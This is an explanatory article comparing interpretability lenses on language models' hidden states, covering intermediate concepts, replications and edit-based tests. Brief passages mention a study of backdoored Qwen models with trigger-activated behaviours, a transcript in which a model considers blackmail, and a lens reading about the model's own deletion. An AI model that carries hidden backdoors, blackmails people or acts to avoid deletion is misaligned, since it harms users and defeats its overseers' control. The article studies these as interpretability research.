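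Some researchers attribute most of the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens to the later positions, on the grounds that present-only versions do only slightly better than the logit lens in the tests on Sonnet 4.5. This is compatible with the finding that all versions perform similarly, because the Jacobian lens's lead is modest on some tasks and a small difference between versions could make up much of it.

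Yan and colleagues' results fit this view less well. They built several versions from the same 200 texts and tested them on six kinds of task. For each prompt, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. They also counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the last, had the actual next word as their top token.

| Pairs of positions used | Concept count, all six tasks | Concept count, multi-step questions | Concept count, arithmetic | Layers showing the next word |
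|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 | 12.82 | 0.94 |
| Present position only | 17.07 | 13.28 | 12.75 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Strongest 20 percent | 22.14 | 16.35 | 17.36 | 1.00 |

The present-only version kept about 91 percent of the full lens's concept count, while the later-only version kept 80 percent. The value of later positions seems to depend on the task. On arithmetic, adding them to the present position made almost no difference. On multi-step questions, which are the most like the Mars prompt, later positions alone did as well as the full lens, and present positions alone did clearly worse.

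Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens in their comparison, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the lead over it comes from later positions. They also give no margins of error and describe the work as unfinished, so small differences, such as the one between 16.58 and 16.75, may not mean anything.

They had expected the two restricted versions to separate predicting the next word from finding intermediate concepts, but averaged over the tasks, removing the present position weakened both. Keeping only the strongest pairs helped more than removing or isolating the present position. Keeping the strongest 20 percent raised the concept count by 18 percent, and keeping the strongest 10 percent did almost as well, but keeping only the strongest 1 percent did worse than the full lens. Large Jacobians may therefore carry much of the useful signal, at least in Qwen3-8B, but on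 Sonnet 4.5, limiting their influence by taking the median made little difference.

### Holding attention fixed

A hidden state can affect later positions through attention in two ways. It supplies content that later positions copy, and it helps determine how strongly they attend to it. An ordinary derivative includes both effects. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version with *frozen attention*, which treats the attention weights as constants and counts only changes in the content.

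Suppose a position has content 4 and attention weight 0.5, so it contributes 2. Suppose also that a small increase in the hidden state raises the content at a rate of 0.2 and the weight at a rate of 0.1. The full derivative of the contribution is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.5. Freezing the weight removes the second term and leaves 0.1.

Freezing attention also corrects part of the distortion that occurs when a lens multiplies a derivative by the state itself. This multiplication doubles a product of two inputs, as it did for xy at (2, 5), giving 20 instead of 10. If x is an attention weight and the lens treats it as a constant, the result is the correct 10. Some distortion remains because the MLP blocks and normalization are nonlinear too.

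On Sonnet 4.5, freezing attention sometimes increased the causal effect of the lens vectors, measured by how much the model's output changed when Gurnee and colleagues removed a vector's component from the hidden state. This may be because changes in attention depend heavily on the other tokens in a text and add mostly noise to the average. But the frozen version can't detect a direction that only attracts attention. If a hidden state marks a word as the answer to the question, and later positions attend to it for that reason, the derivative of the content alone may be zero.

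An experiment by Yom Din and colleagues gives some idea of how much attention matters in later layers. In the 24-layer GPT-2, they replaced the attention blocks with linear maps that work on one position at a time, which stops information from moving between positions, and left the MLP blocks and normalization intact. From about layer 7 on, this preserved more of the model's top predictions than replacing whole layers did. It also did less harm than replacing the MLP blocks or the normalization. They suggest that the model has often finished gathering context by the early layers. However, they tested single sentences, which offer little context to gather, and they measured only the next-word prediction, so a concept that affects a much later word would not have shown up.

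### Reading later tokens with regressions and transplants

A regression can also predict hidden states at later positions. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single hidden state in GPT-J reveals about tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". They trained a linear map from the hidden state at "in" to the final hidden state one position later, where the unembedding should give "York". They fitted a separate map for each of the model's 28 layers and each of four distances, from the next token to the fourth one ahead, using 100,000 tokens of text.

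Such a map can succeed even if the model doesn't plan ahead. If the hidden state at "in" already points to "New", and "York" often follows "New" in the training text, the regression can learn to map "New" to "York". The Jacobian lens doesn't pick up this connection in the same way, because it takes its derivatives on a fixed text. "New" is already the input at the next position, and a small change to the state at "in" doesn't alter that input. The derivative measures only how the state at "in" affects later positions through attention.

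Pal and colleagues also tried a method without a linear map. They ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in", at the same layer. They then checked whether the model would continue with "New York City". Since this works better with some prompts than others, they trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors for each layer.

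The trained prompts worked best, especially in the middle layers. At some layers, they predicted the token after the next one with more than 48 percent accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a bigram model, which uses only how often tokens follow each other. The linear maps did considerably worse than the trained prompts, which suggests that the middle layers hold information about later tokens that the model's own layers can extract but a linear lens can't.

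The comparison somewhat favors the transplants, though. Before the model predicts "York", Pal and colleagues give it "New" as input, while the linear map has only the hidden state from "in". The test also used only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, so accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary text. Accuracy was 26 percent where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent, and 95 percent where that confidence was above 90 percent.

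Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) turned transplants of this kind into a general framework called Patchscopes. A researcher chooses the prompt, position and target layer where the hidden state enters the new run, and can apply a map to the state first. The layers above the target work as usual. If the target is the last layer and the state goes in unchanged, only the output layer remains, and the result is the logit lens. With an earlier target, the unembedding receives a state from the final layer, which is what it was trained to read. Using the same layer as source and target, as Pal and colleagues did, also avoids a mismatch of coordinates where the state enters. But the remaining layers can do further reasoning. A state that represents Mars might produce "Mars" in a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and "red" in a prompt about colors.

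## Whether a good reading predicts the output or shows the steps before it

Belrose and colleagues judge a lens by how closely its readings agree with the model's final prediction, and their own lens does best on that measure. Gurnee and colleagues test whether a lens finds the concepts that the model works out on the way to that prediction, and here their lens does best.

When an intermediate concept differs from the model's answer, no lens can both match the output perfectly and rank that concept first. Suppose the model's output gives 0.9 to "red" and 0.1 to "Mars", the intermediate concept. A lens that already gives this distribution halfway through the model has a KL divergence of zero from the output, but it ranks "red" first. A lens that reverses the two probabilities ranks "Mars" first, and its divergence is about 2.5 bits. The tuned lens is trained to match the output, so a low score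 on intermediate concepts comes partly from the design of the test. Comparing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens is more informative, because neither was trained to match the output.

### Six sets of prompts with known steps

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew in advance an intermediate concept, always a single token, that the model should compute. They call the sets multihop (questions like the Mars prompt), multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry, association and typo. They applied the lenses at one chosen position in each prompt. In the poetry set this was a newline, where the model may already have chosen a rhyme for the next line.

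A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer, and *pass@k* is the share of concepts it recovers. To get one number per lens, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Suppose k runs from 1 to 1,000 and a lens's best ranks for four concepts are 1, 10, 100 and 5,000. Then pass@k is 0.25 for k below 10, 0.5 for k from 10 to 99 and 0.75 for k from 100 to 1,000, and the area is 0.5. Moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

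The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. The chosen positions in those two sets were a period and a newline, where the next token has little to do with the concept, so a lens that predicts the next token was certain to do badly. On intermediate concepts, the logit lens behaves more like the Jacobian lens than the tuned lens, although Barez and colleagues group it with the tuned lens because both mainly estimate the next token.

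Because a success at any layer counts, a lens whose readings change from layer to layer gets more chances than one that repeats the same tokens. With 25 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000, a lens that ordered the tokens at random in every layer would have a pass@k of 0.5 percent at k = 10, but about 40 percent at k = 1,000. The scores also don't reflect how early a lens finds a concept. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that an intermediate concept is often still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. The scores may therefore understate how much the Jacobian lens helps in earlier layers.

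### The same lenses scored on the next token

Gurnee and colleagues also compared each lens's readings with the model's next-token distribution, layer by layer. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens.

They regard the Jacobian lens's high divergence from the output as "a feature rather than a defect", because they didn't design the lens to predict the output. The divergence shows that the lens doesn't find intermediate concepts by predicting the output well. But a lens that returned random tokens would also have a high divergence, so the case for the Jacobian lens still has to rest on the concepts it recovers.

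A tuned lens can also lower the divergence without revealing more about a particular hidden state. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix is practically the identity, and almost all of its difference from the logit lens comes from the bias. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the two lenses' readings became nearly the same. At these depths, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens because it adds the same correction on every prompt.

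*J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* also scored lenses on prediction. Its author, a self-described beginner, used 60 held-out prompts to check how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with the order of the lenses on Claude.

The post's other test is harder to reconcile with the Jacobian lens's purpose. It scored the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on the next five tokens, where the Jacobian lens might be expected to do better because it includes effects on later positions. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse at every distance by about 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth. However, the Jacobian lens measures an average effect on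 later tokens, which is different from predicting them, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The post also didn't test intermediate concepts.

It does contain a useful warning about scores based on ranks. Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the Jacobian matrix's entries made the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever came first in its readings, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The lens had scored well because filler is common. Some intermediate concepts, such as "big" and "nine", are common words too, so a lens could score higher on pass@k just by ranking common words highly. One way to check is to look for the same concepts on prompts that don't involve them. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a related experiment, in which they told the model to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. Without that instruction,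 the concept almost never reached the top of the Jacobian lens's readings.

### Three lenses on the Mars prompt

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. On a prompt that leads from Mars to red, the top tokens were as follows.

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38 to 58 | "color" | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" |
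| Upper layers | "Mars", then "red" | "Mars", then "red" | "red" |
| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" |

The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward, well before "Mars" appears in the other two lenses. "Mars" also appears in some of the tuned lens's readings, but at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If so, it would output "red" at layer 38 mainly because red is a common color. Alternatively, the translator could have learned to map "fourth" and "planet" directly to "red", or the model could already have computed the answer by that layer.

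Prompts about other planets would help separate these explanations. If the tuned lens also began with "red" for Neptune and switched to "blue" only later, it would be predicting a typical color at first. If it gave "blue" from the start, a shortcut or an early answer would be more likely.

The other side-by-side examples follow the same pattern. When the model is asked for the Chinese antonym of "small", the Jacobian lens and the logit lens both show "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese answer. The tuned lens shows the answer from early on. It also shows the next letter of a protein sequence, and whitespace for a poem and a face drawn in text characters. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to show the logit lens and the tuned lens failing, but they also compared all three lenses on ordinary text. Between about 62 and 92 percent of the model's depth, the logit lens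 and Jacobian lens readings grew steadily more alike, while the tuned lens readings stayed far from both. The tuned lens evidently differs from the other two on more than the selected prompts, although disagreement alone can't show which lens is right.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives an example from outside Anthropic. The prompt told models to think of a sport without naming it, and one model wrote about "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. For the same hidden state, the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, both lenses ranked the right word first, but the Jacobian lens gave it a higher probability. These are single readings that the researchers picked as typical of each model, so they illustrate the difference between the lenses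 but don't establish how large it usually is.

### A second lens fitted to upcoming words

If the tuned lens skips ahead because its makers fitted it to the output, other lenses fitted to upcoming words should do so too, even without a translator or a KL loss. The *template lens* allows a rough test. This is the lens that Gurnee and colleagues based on Stein's lemma and built from Claude's passages leading up to common words. Its vector for a word w at each layer is

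t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average hidden state at the end of the passages for w, μ is the average for the other words and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. The word's score is the dot product of t_w with the hidden state, and the unembedding plays no part.

Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 1, and passages leading up to "photosynthesis" raise both by 2 on average. Ignoring λ, the lens vector is (2/4, 2/1), or (0.5, 2). The second number gets four times the weight of the first because a shift of 2 is more unusual for it. Statisticians call this direction a *linear discriminant*. Under standard assumptions, it is the best linear way to tell contexts that lead up to one word from contexts that lead up to others.

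The template lens sometimes skips ahead in early layers, as the explanation predicts. But on 50 multihop prompts with single-token concepts, it found the intermediate concept slightly more often than the Jacobian lens. If fitting a lens to upcoming words were enough to hide intermediate concepts, the template lens should have done about as badly as the tuned lens.

Two other differences between the lenses could account for this. The template lens uses separate passages for each word, so "Mars" gets as much weight as "red", whereas a tuned lens is trained on "Mars" only as often as it appears as the next word in ordinary text. The template lens's vocabulary also has only common words, so its readings can't include the whitespace that fills the tuned lens's readings on poetry. Fitting a lens to upcoming words probably encourages skipping ahead, but the choice of text and vocabulary may matter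 as much. Training a tuned lens on the template passages would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

### Concepts of more than one token

Gurnee and colleagues developed the template lens mainly because the Jacobian lens is hard to extend to words of more than one token. If a model splits "photosynthesis" into "phot" and "osynthesis", the probability of the word is the probability of "phot" times the probability of "osynthesis" after "phot". The model computes the second factor only once "phot" is part of the text, so a researcher would have to add "phot" before taking a derivative. To build a template, the researcher needs only passages that the whole word would follow.

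One test compared the Jacobian lens and the template lens on 126 multihop prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, counting how often each lens ranked the concept in its top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts but got sharply worse as the concepts grew longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens was slightly worse on single tokens but did about equally well at every length. In a transcript where the model considers blackmail, the Jacobian lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens gave "blackmail".

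The template lens requires someone to choose its vocabulary in advance and run the model a few hundred times for each word. A few words rank near the top on many unrelated transcripts, so Gurnee and colleagues filtered them out. The lens also predicts the next word less reliably than its construction might suggest. When the model's next word was in the vocabulary, the final-layer reading had it in the top ten only 67 percent of the time.

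The ideas a single-token lens can find also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen models have many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. The reviewer and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the Jacobian lens's readings after ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry. A model without such a token could represent the same idea, but there would be no single token for the lens to show.

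To read whole phrases without listing them first, Gurnee and colleagues trained two more models to work with Claude Haiku 4.5. One turns a phrase into a template vector. The other, the *oracle*, proposes phrases for a hidden state and is rewarded in training when a weighted sum of their vectors comes close to that state. At most positions the phrases were predictions of the upcoming text, but at periods, newlines and the ends of messages they were often comments on the situation. For example, one transcript contains an email announcing that an AI system will be wiped. At the email's timestamp, the oracle proposed "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while Haiku's continuation was "2 hours ago".

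Training rewarded the oracle in the same way at every position, so the difference probably comes from the hidden states. If so, the same lens might predict the output at one token and show something else at the next. But after the same rescaling by the covariance matrix that the templates use, the phrases accounted for only 31 percent of the variance on average, so a fluent sentence could fit the hidden state only loosely.

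### When a prediction becomes available

Defenders of the tuned lens can accept these results and reply that they concern a different question. Suppose an engineer wants to save computing by stopping the model once its prediction is settled. If the tuned lens reliably gives the model's final answer from 38 percent of the depth onward, the engineer can stop there and skip more than half of the layers. Finding "Mars" at 70 percent would not help. Agreement with the output is the right measure for this purpose, and since the engineer would run the translator too, it doesn't matter whether the translator or the model worked out "red". A researcher who wants to know when the model itself reached "red" does need to know which of them worked it out.

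Even for predictions, the final output isn't always the best standard. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* shows this with text whose true next-token probabilities are known. In its experiments, six open models processed sequences of 20,000 tokens made up of two or three letters. A *hidden Markov model* generated each sequence. This random process moves between hidden states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the letters.

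Suppose one hidden state produces F with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, and both are equally likely at first. The chance of an F is 0.55. Once an F appears, the probability of the first state rises to about 0.82, and if the state rarely changes, the chance of another F rises to about 0.77. To predict as well as possible, a model has to track the probability of each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called the *belief state*.

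After several thousand tokens, the models predicted the letters well but not perfectly. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor built with knowledge of the process but given only the last three to five letters. Yet linear probes on the models' hidden states explained between 83 and 99 percent of the variance in the belief state at the best layer. The hidden states therefore held enough information for better predictions than the models made.

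A tuned lens trained on the true probabilities was usually more accurate than the model's final output, but such a lens can use information that the model does not use. Standard tuned lenses, trained only on the model's output, were also more accurate than that output when applied to the early and middle layers. Their departures from the output improved the predictions, although the usual measure counts every departure as an error.

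The researchers suggest that the middle layers hold a nearly optimal prediction, which later layers then pull toward patterns from ordinary text. This can only be part of the explanation. If the later layers always shifted some probability toward F, the translator would learn the same shift, because it is trained to match the output. The lens can be more accurate than the output only by leaving out errors that an affine map can't reproduce. Suppose the true chance of an F is 0.7, and the model outputs 0.6 on half of the occasions and 0.8 on the rest. A translator that can't distinguish these occasions will learn to predict 0.7, the true chance. This requires the middle layer to hold relevant information, but not a finished prediction.

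The study also doesn't show that differing from the output makes the Jacobian lens's readings better. Judging whether a difference is an improvement requires an independent standard, such as known probabilities or a known intermediate concept.

### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic, which developed the Jacobian lens, also set that standard for intermediate concepts. It published the evaluation prompts with its code and describes them as synthetic and its own work. The researchers could have unintentionally favored the kinds of concept that their lens detects easily.

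*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* provides a partial check. Blank, Bhatia and the reviewer wrote new prompts of all six kinds and fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts of 128 tokens each. They used the logit lens as one of their baselines.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5 | Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | modest | ambiguous |
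| Association | modest | poor scores, counted as a success |
| Multilingual | substantial | succeeded |
| Order of operations | substantial | failed |
| Poetry | substantial | failed |
| Typo | substantial | succeeded |

Only two of the six replications clearly succeeded. The reviewer counted association as a success because the new prompts had only one acceptable answer and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. This is reasonable but leaves room for wishful interpretation. The doubt about multihop comes from an experiment that changed the hidden states. For poetry and arithmetic, the reviewer blames either the weaker model or mistakes in the replication. Overall, the reviewer is still convinced that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens.

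The scores also aren't directly comparable, because the replication used the harmonic mean of the ranks instead of pass@k. Suppose one lens ranks two concepts 1st and 1,000th, and another ranks both 10th. The first lens does better on the harmonic mean, where lower is better, with about 2 against 10. But the second does better on the area under the pass@k curve, with 0.67 against 0.5 when k runs from 1 to 1,000 on a log scale.

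In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on a different task. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt switches on, such as working a certain topic into every answer. They then used each lens to decode the main directions in which this training had changed the weights, and noted the rank of a word that names the behavior. The Jacobian lens had the better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely had the better rank when they combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. Such tokens would hardly affect pass@k, which uses only the best layer for each concept.

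This task involves trained-in behaviors, not steps of reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence for the Jacobian lens. Neither Petrowitsch and colleagues nor the reviewer tested a tuned lens, so its last place on the six prompt sets has no outside check.

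## Whether the model uses the directions a lens reads

A lens can find a concept in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that concept to produce its answer. Suppose a lens ranks "Mars" first at the last word of the Mars prompt. The model may be about to use Mars to recall a color. It may instead have gone directly from "fourth planet" to "red" and represented Mars without using it. It may have already used Mars at an earlier position and left a copy that no later layer uses. Or the state may hold some other concept whose direction overlaps with the lens vector for "Mars". The lens would give the same reading in all four cases. The Jacobian lens has this limitation too, since a direction with a large average effect may have none on a particular prompt.

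*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which the Jacobian lens could read a concept in every task, although only some of the tasks depended on it. Gurnee's team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, each with several tasks. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readings about equally often whatever the task was. The team then replaced Spanish with French in the hidden states over the question. When the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence that the team had inserted.

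A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. To break lines at a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 did this well even though the lens readings contained no numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readings at twenty positions, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

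### Removing, adding and swapping

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state partway through the model and let the remaining layers run. If v is a lens vector scaled to length 1, they can remove it (*ablation*) or add some amount α of it (*steering*):

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v) v

steering: h′ = h + α v

They can also exchange two concepts, which Gurnee and colleagues call patching in lens coordinates:

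swap: h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two concepts' lens vectors. c is the pair of numbers for which Vc is closest to h, and σ swaps those two numbers.

For example, let the lens vectors be (1, 0) for "Mars" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Neptune", and let the hidden state be (4.6, 0.8). This state is 4 times the Mars vector plus 1 times the Neptune vector, so c is (4, 1). The swap changes c to (1, 4), and the new state is 1 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.4, 3.2). In a hidden state with more dimensions, the swap would not change any component at right angles to both vectors. A model that uses Mars to find the color should now answer "blue".

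Ablation is harder to interpret. Removing the Mars vector from the same state leaves (0, 0.8), and the score for "Neptune" drops from 3.4 to 0.64 even though the ablation targeted only "Mars". Lens vectors often overlap, so ablating one can damage several concepts. Ablation can also have no effect because the model has a second copy of the concept elsewhere. Steering can instead overstate a direction's role, because a strong enough push can make a model produce a word through a direction that it doesn't normally use. A successful swap is better evidence because it has to produce one particular new answer, which random damage is unlikely to do.

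### The tuned lens's most important directions

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used ablation to check whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They called their method *causal basis extraction*. It measures the *influence* of a direction v on a function f, which can be either the lens or the rest of the model:

σ(v; f) = average over h of KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))

The function r performs *mean ablation*, which sets the state's component along v to its average over the text instead of to zero. If the first number in a two-number state is 2 on average, mean ablation of that number turns (5, 1) into (2, 1), which is less unusual than the (0, 1) that setting it to zero would produce.

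Belrose and colleagues used an optimizer to find the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then repeatedly found the most influential direction at right angles to those already found. They removed each direction from the model's hidden states, at all positions at once, and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between influence on the lens and influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction with a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

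They also tested whether an edit to the state changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. If an edit makes the lens favor "dog", it should make the model favor "dog" too. For each lens, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text. They then compared the changes in the two outputs using a kind of cosine similarity between log probabilities. In Pythia 160M, the agreement was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

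These results are good evidence against the claim that the tuned lens relies on correlations the model ignores, at least for the lens's main directions. But they don't show that its readings match the model's intermediate steps. A translator that had learned to go straight from "fourth" and "planet" to "red" would pass both tests even though its readings never include "Mars", because removing "fourth" would change the lens's output and the model's in the same way.

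### Steering with lenses in 2024

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared lenses with other ways of steering a model. To steer with a lens, they turned a hidden state into token scores with the logit lens or the tuned lens, raised one token's score to α times the highest score, and converted the scores back into a hidden state with an approximate inverse of the lens. The other methods included probes, steering vectors (average differences between hidden states on contrasting texts) and sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned set. People or models label these directions afterward.

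The team tried to make four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, mention topics such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco in reply to 210 open-ended prompts. Another model rated the coherence of the text. Among the edits, those made with the two lenses generally did best. While coherence stayed close to normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any edit on the three models that could follow such a request. The lenses also need suitable tokens, so the team could not use the logit lens to make a model write in French.

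The edits made with lenses were nearly at right angles to those made with sparse autoencoders, even when both succeeded. Very different directions can therefore make a model write about the same topic, such as yoga, so success with one of them doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses it. The benchmark also favored edits that put a word into the output, which a row of the unembedding does most directly, whereas an intermediate concept such as Mars has to change the answer without appearing in it.

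### Swapping an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues ran that kind of test on their sets of prompts with known steps. For each lens, they removed its vector for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the original and new outputs. On the multihop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

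Some of this difference may arise because the Jacobian lens's matrix gives more weight to directions that the later layers respond to strongly. Removing one of its vectors could therefore disturb the output more even if the vector represented the concept no better. This objection applies less to swaps. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing spider with ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

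On 50 two-step questions, the researchers swapped the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind and counted how often the answer matching the new concept ranked first. With Jacobian lens vectors, this worked 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens and tuned lens vectors worked substantially less often on all three models.

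Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier, at the median, than swapping the answers' own vectors. This suggests that swapping "spider" doesn't change the answer directly through a bit of "8" contained in its vector, since both kinds of swap should then start to work at the same depth. The evidence is weaker for other models, since both kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B.

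Swaps were less reliable when the researchers used the same vector in many roles, such as replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. They succeeded in 76 of 192 cases across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 cases at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worked worst. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors had low cosine similarity with the original hidden state. The model may do its arithmetic on small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them along directions that the lens vectors miss.

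### Concepts split into two parts

A successful swap doesn't show that lens vectors are special, because some other direction for the same concept might work as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they gave the model a "Tell me about" prompt, recorded the hidden state just before its answer, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component, a sum of at most 16 lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

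In one task, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five. The researchers repeated the experiment on 90 two-step questions, where a swap succeeded only if the new answer ranked first. For these questions, they averaged concept vectors over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept and used J-space components of up to 25 lens vectors.

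| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder has an effect that doesn't pass through the J-space. Later layers could detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space, but holding the coordinates fixed prevents this. Doing so removed almost all of the remainder's effect, so most of that effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

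The two-step questions are stronger evidence than the naming task because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. The lens selects directions that make a model more likely to output a word, so we would expect them to affect which word it names. In the naming task, the researchers also scaled all edits to the same size. A component with 6.5 percent of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length, so this scaling made the J-space component about four times as strong as it was in the concept vector and hardly changed the remainder. The result shows that the J-space component has more effect per unit of length, not that it contributes more at its original size.

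In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed much more of the J-space. At every position in a band of layers, they took out the ten most active lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output next. In the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely fell, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop. The edit also hurt performance on math problems much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it then had less to keep in its hidden states.

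### One word readable in two places

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) introduce a viewer that lets a user read a hidden state with the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, edit it and rerun the layers above. They tested it on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, and the rest of the experiment used only the questions it got right.

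At the city's name, the right state was among the Jacobian lens's top five tokens from a median of layer 7 onward, and among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. For the other cities, the country appeared at layer 15 with the Jacobian lens and layer 24 with the logit lens. A wrong state from another question never reached the top five of either lens at the city's name.

Their swap removes the old concept's component and adds s times as much of the new one:

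h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

where d_old and d_new are lens vectors of length 1. With s = 4, replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The Jacobian lens's vectors redirected 92 percent of the American answers at layer 21 and 98 percent of the others at layer 18, about as often as copying the entire hidden state from a prompt about another city. The logit lens's vectors managed 38 and 25 percent. Random edits never worked.

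"Texas" was also readable at the last word, "is", from layer 23 on, but the same swap there gave the new capital in at most 8 percent of American cases and 22 percent of the others. To find out when the information moves, Zahedi and colleagues copied single hidden states from a prompt about Oakland. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the state at the last word changed it only from layer 25 on. They call this point the *handoff*. After it, "Texas" is still readable at "Dallas", but editing that hidden state no longer changes the answer.

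They conclude that the model works out the capital from the copy of Texas at the city's name and doesn't use the copy at the last word. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. On the Dallas prompt, the swap at the last word made the model answer "California". An edit at strength 4 so close to the output may have pushed the new state's name into the answer before any layer could look up its capital, so the failed swap doesn't rule out that the model used the copy of Texas there.

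The order of the readings can also be misleading. For cities outside the United States, the capital appeared at the last word no later than the country in 77 percent of cases, as if the model had memorized the capital for each city without using the country. But swapping the country at the city's name redirected 98 percent of those answers. The country can evidently determine the answer even when it doesn't appear before the capital, though an edit this strong doesn't prove that it normally does.

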